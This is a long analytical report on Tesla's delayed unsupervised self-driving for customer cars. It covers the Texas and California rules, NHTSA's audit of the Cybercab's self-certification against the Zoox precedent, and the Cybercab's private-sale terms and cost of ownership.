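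The delay hurts an owner in an Austin suburb with a 2026 Model Y the most, because that owner had the most to gain. The car has AI4, recent cameras and the same body as Tesla's taxis, which already drive in the neighborhood. If Musk's guess had been right, the car might have been earning fares this winter. The owner must now wait about six months longer and can't yet tell whether enrolling would make money. Even if Tesla meets the new date, the owner may still have to supervise the car on the way to work.

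The third owner has the same car in rural Ohio. Under the gradual release that Musk described in April, this owner could have expected to get unsupervised driving eventually, but there is no fleet nearby to enrol in. In July Elluswamy said that Tesla would eventually operate across whole states instead of opening one city at a time, but he didn't say when, and Tesla has yet to start in Ohio. Until then, version 15 should make supervised driving less tiring.

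This owner is also the most likely to end up with an outdated computer. The longer Tesla takes to reach rural Ohio, the more likely its engineers will by then be writing software for AI4 Plus or AI5, and a 2026 Model Y will be getting a "lite" version of its own.

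## What regulators allow

Tesla's two targets come under different laws. In the United States, the federal government decides what equipment a new car must have, while each state decides who may operate a car on its roads and whether it needs a human driver. A customer's Model Y has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so whether it may drive unsupervised depends mainly on the state. A Cybercab lacks all three, which raises an unsettled question about the federal equipment rules.

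### Federal law and cars with normal controls

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, but none of them tests how well software drives. NHTSA, the agency that enforces them, acknowledged in a July 2026 ruling that it has "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Tesla needs no federal approval to send a Model Y an update that lets it drive with nobody watching, because the update doesn't change the car's equipment.

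NHTSA is unlikely to set performance standards for automated vehicles in time to affect Tesla's 2027 date. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a $5 million programme to develop the first such standards, but the programme will run for three years, until about mid-2029.

NHTSA can still act against a car that turns out to have a safety defect. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, concerns what FSD does when visibility is poor. Investigators want to know whether the software detects the problem and alerts the driver in time. They have moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA can ask for a recall. Timely warnings would resolve this concern, but they would not make the car safe to use unsupervised, because there would be no driver to alert.

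### Texas

Texas has most of the Robotaxi service and some of the country's most permissive rules. Under the state's Transportation Code, a car may drive without a licensed human operating it if it can obey traffic laws, carries a recording device, complies with federal standards, and is registered and insured. The code does not limit this to companies, so a private owner could in principle sleep while the car drives, without needing the state's permission. Cities cannot add their own rules.

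Since 28 May 2026, a company has also needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The company must declare that its cars meet the conditions above and can stop safely on their own if the system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The department can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

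Enrolling a customer's car in the fleet would be commercial use, so the car would presumably have to run under Tesla's authorisation. That would give Tesla a reason to be selective about which cars it accepts, because if an enrolled car with a badly refitted camera hurt somebody, the department might restrict Tesla's own taxis too.

Texas law is less clear about who would be operating that car. Since 2017 it has treated "the owner of the automated driving system" as the operator for traffic offences. Tesla is that owner in its own taxis. But the law defines the system as hardware and software together, and in an enrolled Model Y the customer owns the computer and cameras while Tesla owns the software. Tesla seems the likelier operator during paid rides, since it would hold the authorisation and choose the trips. During personal unsupervised use, the customer might well get the ticket if the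 car ran a red light. This rule covers only traffic offences, so it would not settle who compensates an injured cyclist.

The Texas legislature is due to meet from January to the end of May 2027 and could clarify the law's wording. But new Texas laws usually take effect in September unless two-thirds of each chamber votes for an earlier date. If Tesla launches on time, it will probably have to do so under the current wording.

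### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and letting the public use them (deployment). Charging for driverless rides also requires a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. Tesla does not have the permits for driverless service.

California allows private ownership of automated cars, but a manufacturer needs a deployment permit to sell or lease them to the public. In 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for a level 3 system in cars it sells to private buyers. Until Tesla has a deployment permit, it cannot lawfully switch on unsupervised driving in customers' cars in California.

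California's Vehicle Code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". An owner asleep behind the wheel would be the operator. If the driver's seat of an enrolled car is empty, the operator would probably be Tesla, because it sends the car out, although a lawyer could try to argue that it is the passenger who taps a button to start the ride. The state handles traffic offences more simply. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks the rules.

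Tesla can meet its 2027 date without California, because a few enrolled cars in Austin would be enough. Texas already lets companies run driverless taxis, and its law does not seem to require that the company own them. Software and fleet management are therefore more likely than regulators to be delaying customers there. Owners in California could wait much longer, because Tesla would still need the state's permits after finishing everything else.

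### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

A manufacturer certifies for itself that a car's design meets every applicable standard, and can then sell the car without NHTSA's approval. The agency checks afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), Tesla said before the Cybercab's launch that it was relying on this process, which every carmaker uses.

On 3 September, the first day the public could pay to ride in a Cybercab, NHTSA opened an audit query, a formal examination of how Tesla had reached its conclusion. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page document that opened the query, estimates that the query covers 1,000 cars. According to the document, the agency will consider how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable to the Cybercab".

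A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, which a company has to answer under oath. It contained 21 requests and set a deadline of 30 September. The penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully is up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). In the order, NHTSA also reminded Tesla that a company may not certify a car if it has reason to know that the certificate is "false or misleading in a material respect".

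Some of the requests concern particular parts. The braking standard, FMVSS 135, requires that service brakes "be activated by means of a foot control," which the Cybercab doesn't have. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA also asked about mirrors and turn signals, which are supposed to cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

The regulator also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. The opening document suggests this possibility by describing the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. Nobody has shown that Tesla certified the car with a pedal and then removed the pedal, but doing so could have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

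Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer NHTSA's order. NHTSA gave it until 30 October, and the public version of Tesla's reply is a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Companies often withhold test data and drawings from such replies. Withholding the legal reasoning too is less common, and NHTSA has published at least part of the letter in which Zoox (2022) answered a similar order. By early December, NHTSA had announced no finding on the Cybercab, so Tesla's certification still stands and it can deliver Cybercabs to customers while the audit continues.

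### The arguments on each side

Tesla's answer is secret, so outsiders have to infer its argument from its earlier statements and NHTSA's questions. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla says the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) says Tesla insists that rules on manual controls do not apply to the car. These positions are compatible because a manufacturer certifies that a car meets all *applicable* standards, so if the pedal rule does not apply, a car without a pedal complies.

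Tesla can reasonably argue that the brake pedal rule doesn't apply to the Cybercab. The rule dates from 1995, when every car had a driver, and its purpose is to let the driver stop the car. A Cybercab has no driver, and a passenger who stepped on a pedal by accident could stop it in the middle of a junction. NHTSA accepts much of this reasoning. In a proposal about windscreen wipers and defrosters, NHTSA (2026) wrote that these systems "do not fulfill the same safety need" in a car that nobody can drive by hand. Tesla also doesn't have to justify leaving out an accelerator pedal, because no federal standard requires one, as NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal for *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

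Tesla can also argue that it hid nothing. Moravy said on the July earnings call that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and that the two were working on it together, though he stopped short of saying they were "in lockstep". If his account is accurate, it would be hard to portray the certificate as an attempt to deceive.

NHTSA's case relies on the wording of FMVSS 135, which makes no exception for cars without drivers. When it announced the audit, the agency said that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes rewriting them. In 2022 it amended 13 crash-protection standards to account for cars without manual controls, which suggests that it makes such exceptions by changing the text. In *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley advises manufacturers that the existing braking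 rule continues to apply until a new one takes effect.

NHTSA had already treated a missing brake pedal as an apparent violation in another company's car, so Tesla had reason to know how the agency read the standard. Tesla could reply that an agency may rewrite a rule merely to remove doubt about it, but for the brake pedal that is the weaker argument.

### What happened to Zoox

That company was Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox certified it on 30 June 2022, using much the same reasoning as Tesla. NHTSA sent questions that September and opened an audit query on 3 March 2023, in wording that NHTSA (2023) nearly repeated for Tesla. Otto Matheke, who investigated Zoox, later approved opening the Tesla file.

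In 2024, three NHTSA employees inspected vehicles at a Zoox site in Las Vegas, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. They recorded apparent violations of eight standards, including missing brake pedals, mirrors, wipers and defoggers. Zoox then dropped its argument that the vehicles complied and asked for an exemption, which NHTSA granted on 4 August 2025 for demonstration rides only.

Zoox needed a second exemption to run a commercial service, which took effect on 31 July 2026 and lasts two years. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, finding that it would be at least as safe overall as a fully compliant vehicle. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA controls their operation through authorisations that can expand as the technology improves.

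Tesla would rather not follow because of the terms. Its Texas factory can build 125,000 Cybercabs a year, fifty times the limit. Moravy answered "No" when asked on X in April whether the limit would apply to the Cybercab, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

Zoox's exemption helps Tesla in one respect. NHTSA said in the ruling that it had no authority to require better driving from the software when deciding on an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that this removes Tesla's camera-only system from the dispute over certification. He is probably right, but the ruling doesn't help Tesla with the brake pedal. NHTSA had to exempt Zoox from the braking standard, which implies that the standard applies to cars without drivers.

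The Zoox audit took 29 months from opening to exemption. At that pace, Tesla's audit would end in February 2029. NHTSA expects to have rewritten the standards long before then, so a slow audit benefits Tesla.

### The rules NHTSA wants to change

NHTSA has proposed changes to the standards for gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tyre labels and brakes. It also plans to revise those for mirrors, lighting, dashboard controls, electronic stability control, and sun visors and warning labels. NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished these revisions.

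The braking proposal of 26 June, which matters most to Tesla, would require a foot pedal only in cars with manual controls. A Cybercab would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car, and passengers in every seat would have to be able to see the brake warning light. Sidley notes that onboard systems would have to work the brakes, which would rule out a design that relied on outside signals. Tesla staff sometimes drive its taxis remotely, so the company might have to show that a Cybercab can brake without them. The proposal doesn't say how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop.

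NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August, and said in September that it hoped to finish its updates "in the coming months". Even if it finishes quickly, the updated rules might not cover the first Cybercabs. The proposal on wipers and defrosters would apply only to cars built at least 180 days after the final rule is published. If NHTSA had published the brake rule on 5 December with the same delay, the new wording would apply only to cars built from 3 June 2027, so a Cybercab delivered this month would still be subject to the old wording.

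### How the audit could end

| Outcome | Cybercabs already sold | Cybercabs not yet sold |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading | Owners notice nothing | Tesla can sell any number |
| Tesla obtains an exemption | NHTSA may choose to include them | Up to 2,500 a year |
| New standards arrive before a finding | The old standards still apply, but NHTSA may not pursue the matter | Tesla can sell cars that meet the new standards |
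| NHTSA finds a violation but excuses it as harmless | Owners keep their cars unchanged | Tesla needs an exemption or new standards |
| NHTSA finds a violation and requires a recall | Tesla must repair, replace or buy back the cars | Sales stop until Tesla fixes the design |

An exemption has become a better fallback for Tesla than it was for Zoox. When NHTSA cleared Zoox in July, it also announced an interim rule that lets the agency extend exemptions to cars a company has already built. Before the rule, Tesla might have obtained permission for its next 2,500 Cybercabs but not for the ones already on the road.

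A recall would be awkward because Tesla's usual remedy, a software update, cannot add a brake pedal. NHTSA (2025), for example, recorded a free software update as the remedy when some Teslas had parking lights brighter than federal standards allow. Here, Tesla would have to fit controls to a car designed without them or refund owners, less an allowance for wear. Refunding 1,000 cars at the full price of $29,990 would cost about $30 million, which Tesla could easily afford, but losing the right to sell the car would hurt it far more.

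A recall alone would not bar owners from using a Cybercab. But Texas allows driverless cars on its roads only if they comply with federal standards, so a federal finding of noncompliance could give the state grounds to stop them. Owners could not drive the cars themselves in the meantime.

Tesla would have a good case that the violation is harmless, since NHTSA has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars like the Cybercab. It could also challenge a recall order in court. NHTSA has let the Cybercab service continue during the audit and, like Tesla, wants to change the rules, so an exemption or a new standard looks more likely than a forced buyback. Still, a buyer this December would be relying on a legal argument that Zoox abandoned and that Tesla has not made public.

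## What a Cybercab buyer gets

Unlike Model 3 and Model Y owners, a Cybercab owner cannot drive the car themselves while waiting for unsupervised driving, so the software has to work from the day the car arrives. Tesla nevertheless plans to deliver the first private Cybercabs in December 2026, at least three months before the quarter it has given for unsupervised driving in other customers' cars.

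### From fleet buyers to private buyers

Tesla looked for business customers first. *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* (Dow, 2026) reported on 3 September that the company had begun circulating a "Robotaxi interest form" for firms that might run their own robotaxi network or provide services to one. The Tesla news site Teslarati lists the form's categories as buying Cybercabs for a fleet, mobility hubs and infrastructure, collaboration on events, and "other". A Tesla representative would contact anyone with a commercial interest, but filling in the form did not place an order.

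Dow objected that Tesla was inviting outside companies to earn money from its self-driving software while owners it had promised passive income were still waiting.

On 13 November Tesla announced that it was inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab "for personal use". The customers in Moravy's October target therefore seem to have been private buyers, not the transport companies that Moon had expected. Tesla may still sell to fleets later, but individuals are probably easier first customers. A taxi firm would want to carry paying passengers from the first day and would lose money whenever a car got stuck, while an enthusiast with a second car at home can tolerate more problems.

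The price is $29,990 before taxes, plus an Autonomy Subscription of $299 a month, with the first month included. Buyers also pay a $1,000 non-refundable deposit when they order, and the order page showed deliveries in Austin (Klender, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, 2026). The deposit holds a delivery window in December, but Tesla does not guarantee the date (TechSpot, *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers, but it won't move*, 2026). A buyer whose car arrives late may be unable to get the $1,000 back.

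Tesla has not said how it chooses whom to invite or how many cars it will sell this way. In *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*, Levin called the Cybercab Tesla's cheapest vehicle ever but could not tell whether the public would ever be able to order one. Musk said at the shareholder meeting on 3 December that wider sales would come sometime in 2027.

### Whether Tesla has delivered any

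No private buyer seems to have had a Cybercab by the time of that meeting. Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" in December but admitted that the company had not finished the software an owner would need. Levin quotes him as expecting it in "a week or two", or between 10 and 17 December, which would leave Tesla two or three weeks to install the software and deliver cars before the end of the year. On 4 December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) still described the sales as upcoming.

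Moravy's aim is easy to meet because he gave no number. Tesla could hand over a single Cybercab on 31 December and say that it had delivered on time. Tesla says it has more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, so if "a few" means ten, private buyers will have about 1% of them. *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one* (Mehrotra, 2026) drew attention to the small share for private buyers in October, after Musk said that Tesla would keep nearly all the cars.

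Marques Brownlee, a well-known technology reviewer on YouTube, doubts that a Cybercab costing less than $30,000 will reach a customer by the end of 2026. He had said he would shave his head if one did. When Musk mocked him about the pledge after orders opened, Brownlee replied that he thought his hair was safe, TechSpot reports.

### Where the car works

Tesla's email to invited buyers said the Cybercab was available only in "supported service areas". Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* lists eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Within each city, the car can drive only in the part Tesla has opened.

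That part may not match the Robotaxi zone. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026), the contract limits the car to areas Tesla has enabled for Robotaxi, but the map for personal use may be different, and Tesla may change it. A buyer in the Austin suburb of Round Rock might see Robotaxis pass her house every day and still be unable to use her Cybercab there. Before ordering, she would need to see the map for private cars and accept that it could shrink after she had paid.

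Tesla has sound reasons to keep control of the map, since its cars may handle a new junction badly or a state may restrict where they can go. If Tesla removes a street from the map, a Robotaxi passenger who lives there can take a bus or call another taxi, but a Cybercab owner has a $29,990 car that cannot leave the driveway. Neither EconoTimes nor *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026), which draws on the sales agreements, mentions any refund for that owner.

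Tesla's taxis run only from 6 a.m. to midnight. If Tesla applies the same hours to private cars, an owner who finishes work at 2 a.m. will need another way home.

The Cybercab cannot carry anyone outside the zone, and its owner cannot drive it by hand to a garage, a relative's house or a new city. Someone who bought one in Austin and then moved to Denver for a job would have to transport it by lorry and could not use it there.

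### If the owner stops paying

An owner who cancels the subscription, or whose account Tesla suspends, cannot use the Cybercab on public roads. Potter says Tesla can suspend the driving features if an owner violates the subscription terms. Tesla charges $99 a month for FSD (Supervised) on its other models, but owners who cancel that plan can still drive the car themselves.

Tesla can also raise the price with 30 days' notice. Owners accept a change in the rules by continuing to use the service, according to TechSpot, and those who cancel partway through a month get no refund for the rest of it. This gives Tesla a lot of power over people who have already bought the car. If it doubled the price of FSD (Supervised), many subscribers would cancel and drive themselves, but Cybercab owners would have to pay the higher price or leave the car parked.

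Some continuing fee is reasonable, because a driverless car needs updates, a data connection and people who can help when something goes wrong, and Tesla has to pay for these as long as the car is on the road. But Tesla could have charged for them and still limited how fast the fee can rise. A buyer's only reassurance about future increases is Musk's opinion. He called $299 "too high" on X and suggested about $115, roughly what owners of other models pay for FSD and connectivity. Tesla was still listing $299 afterwards.

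### Rescuing a stuck car

When one of Tesla's taxis gets stuck, an employee can drive it out remotely. Musk said on 3 December that a private owner would need software to use a Cybercab and "not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". Tesla had not yet finished that software. Modern Robotics & A.I. took him to mean a tool that would let owners recover the car themselves.

If a Cybercab gets stuck behind a fallen branch, the passenger cannot steer round it, as a Model Y driver could, because the car has no steering wheel. Until the new software arrives, the passenger depends on Tesla's remote staff or a tow truck. The subscription includes remote support and roadside assistance, so the owner should not have to pay for the tow but may have to wait for it.

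Musk did not explain how an owner would move the car. A phone app might let the passenger approve a route proposed by the software, which would still do the driving. Or the app might let the owner steer the car. Potter also mentions a hidden joystick in the Cybercab, which could serve the same purpose if Tesla let owners use it. Steering by app or joystick would free the car in more situations than approving a route, but it would put an untrained person in charge when the software has failed. Tesla's own employees have hit things while steering its taxis remotely.

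To Tesla's credit, Musk acknowledged this problem before the company delivered any cars. Still, it is a basic problem to leave unsolved a few weeks before delivery, because Tesla has known since it designed the car that no owner would be able to drive it.

### Lending and selling

Muller reports that owners generally cannot lend a Cybercab unless they ride along, although Tesla can allow exceptions through its app. This takes away one of the main attractions of a self-driving car. A father could ride with his daughter to football practice, but he would need Tesla's permission to send her alone or to have the car pick up his wife from the station.

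Selling the car also requires Tesla's permission. An owner who sells or transfers it without permission owes at least $50,000, about two-thirds more than the car's price, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Tesla used a similar clause for its Cybertruck pickup. The technology site BGR quotes an earlier Cybertruck contract that let Tesla demand $50,000 or the proceeds of the sale, whichever was greater. Tesla later removed the damages but kept a first right to buy the truck back. That restriction lasted only for the first year of ownership. Muller mentions no such limit for the Cybercab.

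Tesla probably wanted to stop people from reselling scarce Cybertrucks at a profit, and it may have the same motive with the Cybercab, since it is selling so few. It also has a practical reason to know who owns each Cybercab, because a new owner will need a subscription, a home inside the zone and someone to respond when the car gets stuck.

Tesla might have trouble collecting the $50,000. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss, and it seems unlikely that the resale of a $29,990 car would cost Tesla $50,000. Tesla's ability to switch the car off is a much stronger deterrent to resale, because a sensible buyer would not take a used Cybercab without first making sure that Tesla would keep it running.

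### Crashes and insurance

Owners have to arrange their own insurance, even though Tesla's software does all the driving. Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover a privately owned driverless car or how Tesla and the owner would split liability for a crash.

Tesla's terms for FSD (Supervised) are much clearer. Customers and any drivers they authorise are "always responsible" for operating the car safely, and for speeding and parking tickets. In a dispute with the customer, Tesla will pay at most the amount of one monthly subscription payment. Those terms make some sense for a car whose driver can brake, but they would make very little for a Cybercab, whose owner can do almost nothing to prevent a crash.

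An owner can still be at fault in other ways, such as by leaving mud on a camera, since EconoTimes lists cleaning among the owner's responsibilities. An insurer pricing the policy would have to guess how a court would divide the blame, because there is no history of claims from private driverless cars.

The contract also can't settle what Tesla and the owner owe somebody the car injures. They can agree on how to split any damages, but the injured person hasn't signed the contract and can sue both. Buyers should therefore get a written insurance quote before they pay the deposit, because a Cybercab that nobody will insure could not legally drive in Texas.

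### Carrying passengers for money

When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, he described a $30,000 car that could earn its owners money on Tesla's network while they slept. He did not mention a subscription. Tesla has kept to the price, but the first buyers cannot count on that income.

Reports differ on how firm the restriction is. TechSpot writes that the terms rule out ride-hailing, deliveries and Tesla's own network. Muller and EconoTimes both say that an owner needs Tesla's authorisation for such work, so Tesla could allow it later. Their version is more likely to be right, because both describe this part of the agreement in more detail and Tesla clearly expects customers' cars to join its fleet. The difference has no practical effect for someone taking delivery in December, because Tesla has not yet opened the network to private cars.

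The delay to 2027 therefore affects Cybercab buyers by postponing their income from rides. If Tesla enrols customers' cars in the second quarter, a buyer who receives a Cybercab at the end of December will make three to six subscription payments, totalling about $900 to $1,800, before they can earn anything from it. After that, an owner who kept $5 from each ride would need about 60 rides a month to cover the fee.

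On 3 December Musk again described a network that owners could join and leave, comparing it to Uber and Airbnb, but gave no starting date. He seemed less keen on the idea than he had been in 2024. When an investor said he wanted to own a Cybercab, Musk told him that "the taxi life is a hard life", because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars and the owner would have to clean up afterwards.

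### Why the Cybercab comes first

Tesla's two dates for "customer cars" don't conflict, because they are for different uses. Elluswamy's date, the second quarter of 2027, was for fleet enrolment. Under the Cybercab terms, the first buyers would get personal unsupervised use in certain areas, for which Tesla has given other owners no date, but they could not earn fares. They would have to wait for fleet enrolment like everyone else.

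That removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why a Cybercab owner should be able to sleep on the way to work months before the owner of a new Model Y. Tesla uses both models as taxis with the same software.

The trial's small scale helps explain why Tesla can start in December. It is limited to a few chosen owners in Austin, where Tesla's cars have already driven millions of miles without supervision. Privately owned Cybercabs will use the same streets as those carrying fares, and if something goes wrong, Tesla can phone every owner in an afternoon. This doesn't explain why Tesla chose the Cybercab, since it could run an equally small trial with a few Model Ys.

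Maintenance is a better reason. Muller reports that the subscription covers routine maintenance, including tyres and windscreen replacements, so Tesla can keep private Cybercabs, which will all be new, in much the same condition as its own. Existing Model Y owners bought their cars without such a subscription, so Tesla would first have to inspect a much larger and more varied group of cars. Cybercab owners are still responsible for cleaning, so dirty cameras remain a problem.

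The lack of controls may also make a private Cybercab simpler to release than the same software in a car with a steering wheel, though Tesla has not given this as a reason. A Model Y that drives unsupervised in Austin would need its driver's attention again at the edge of the zone. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car has to wake them in time or find a safe place to stop. Tesla also has to make sure that drivers don't confuse the supervised and unsupervised modes. A Cybercab never hands over to a human because it never leaves the zone.

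A third possibility is that the December date will slip. Tesla has missed many others, and the owners' software was still unfinished on 3 December. But the Cybercab would stay ahead unless the December date slipped past the end of March, assuming the later date held. A delay also wouldn't explain why Tesla planned for the Cybercab to come first.

### What three years would cost

A buyer who keeps the car for three years makes 35 payments of $299, or $10,465, because the purchase price includes the first month. With the $29,990 purchase price, the total is $40,455 before taxes, insurance, electricity and any repairs the subscription does not cover.

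The total depends on what Tesla does with the fee:

| Monthly fee | 35 payments | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| $115, as Musk suggested | $4,025 | $34,015 |
| $299, as listed | $10,465 | $40,455 |
| $299 in the first year, then $399 | $12,865 | $42,855 |

At the listed fee, the total rises to about $47,600 over five years and $65,600 over ten. TechSpot notes that the five-year figure is more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y. That comparison is slightly unfair to the Cybercab because it includes the cost of software only for that car. An ordinary Tesla bought for about $36,900 would cost $40,455 over three years with FSD (Supervised) at $99 a month. Its owner would pay separately for tyres but could drive it to another state.

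Electricity would add only about $280 a year for 10,000 miles of driving, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to Teslarati, the Cybercab has a 48-kilowatt-hour battery and a range of nearly 300 miles, so that distance would take about 34 full charges. Insurance will cost more than electricity, possibly much more.

Inside a zone, a buyer can sleep or read while his own car drives him, which no private owner could do before. A man who lives, works and shops in central Austin but sees too poorly to drive could leave a coat and a folding chair in the boot and set off without waiting for a taxi. Over three years, the $40,455 he would pay comes to about $37 a day. If a Robotaxi ride cost $10, he would have to take nearly four every day to spend as much. If Tesla let him sell the car for $15,000 at the end, the cost would fall to about $23 a day, or a little over two rides. A couple who travel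 together several times a day might save money by buying, but most people in the zone would do better to call a Robotaxi, which Tesla insures, charges and cleans.

A buyer outside a zone would pay the same $40,455 for a car that has to stay parked. Many buyers will have an office inside the zone but an airport, a school or a relative outside it. They would need a second car or a taxi for those trips, which would add to the cost of owning a Cybercab.

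### Whether the car is useless

The Cybercab comes with self-driving software wherever Tesla supports private use, under terms Tesla published three weeks after the October call. Those terms undercut Dow's claim on the day of the call that the car would be useless to private buyers because it would have "no steering wheel and no self-driving software", though that was an understandable inference from the 2027 date.

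The charge is therefore wrong only for an owner who stays inside the zone and keeps paying for the subscription, and only if Tesla finishes the rescue software. Ghoshal (2026), who had seen the terms, was milder in *You really shouldn't bother buying your own Tesla Cybercab*, calling the car a questionable purchase because of the subscription and the limited areas. That verdict is fair for most people.

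Tesla's defence is Moravy's October plan to start small and learn from the first owners, which is sensible for a machine that nobody has owned before. A few households could soon show Tesla how often owners forget to clean the cameras, what happens when someone parks in a garage with no phone signal, and how long a stranded passenger will wait before getting out into traffic. Tesla can't learn much of this from its taxis, because employees look after them.

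Tesla can't learn much about safety from a few cars, though. Ten private Cybercabs, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would need more than five years to match the distance Tesla's taxis covered in their best week before the October call. The choice of owners could also make the results look too good. If Tesla invites enthusiasts who live in the middle of the zone and own another car, it will hear few complaints about trips the Cybercab could not make. Tesla would learn more from a buyer near the boundary who has no other way to get to work, but that buyer would take the biggest risk.
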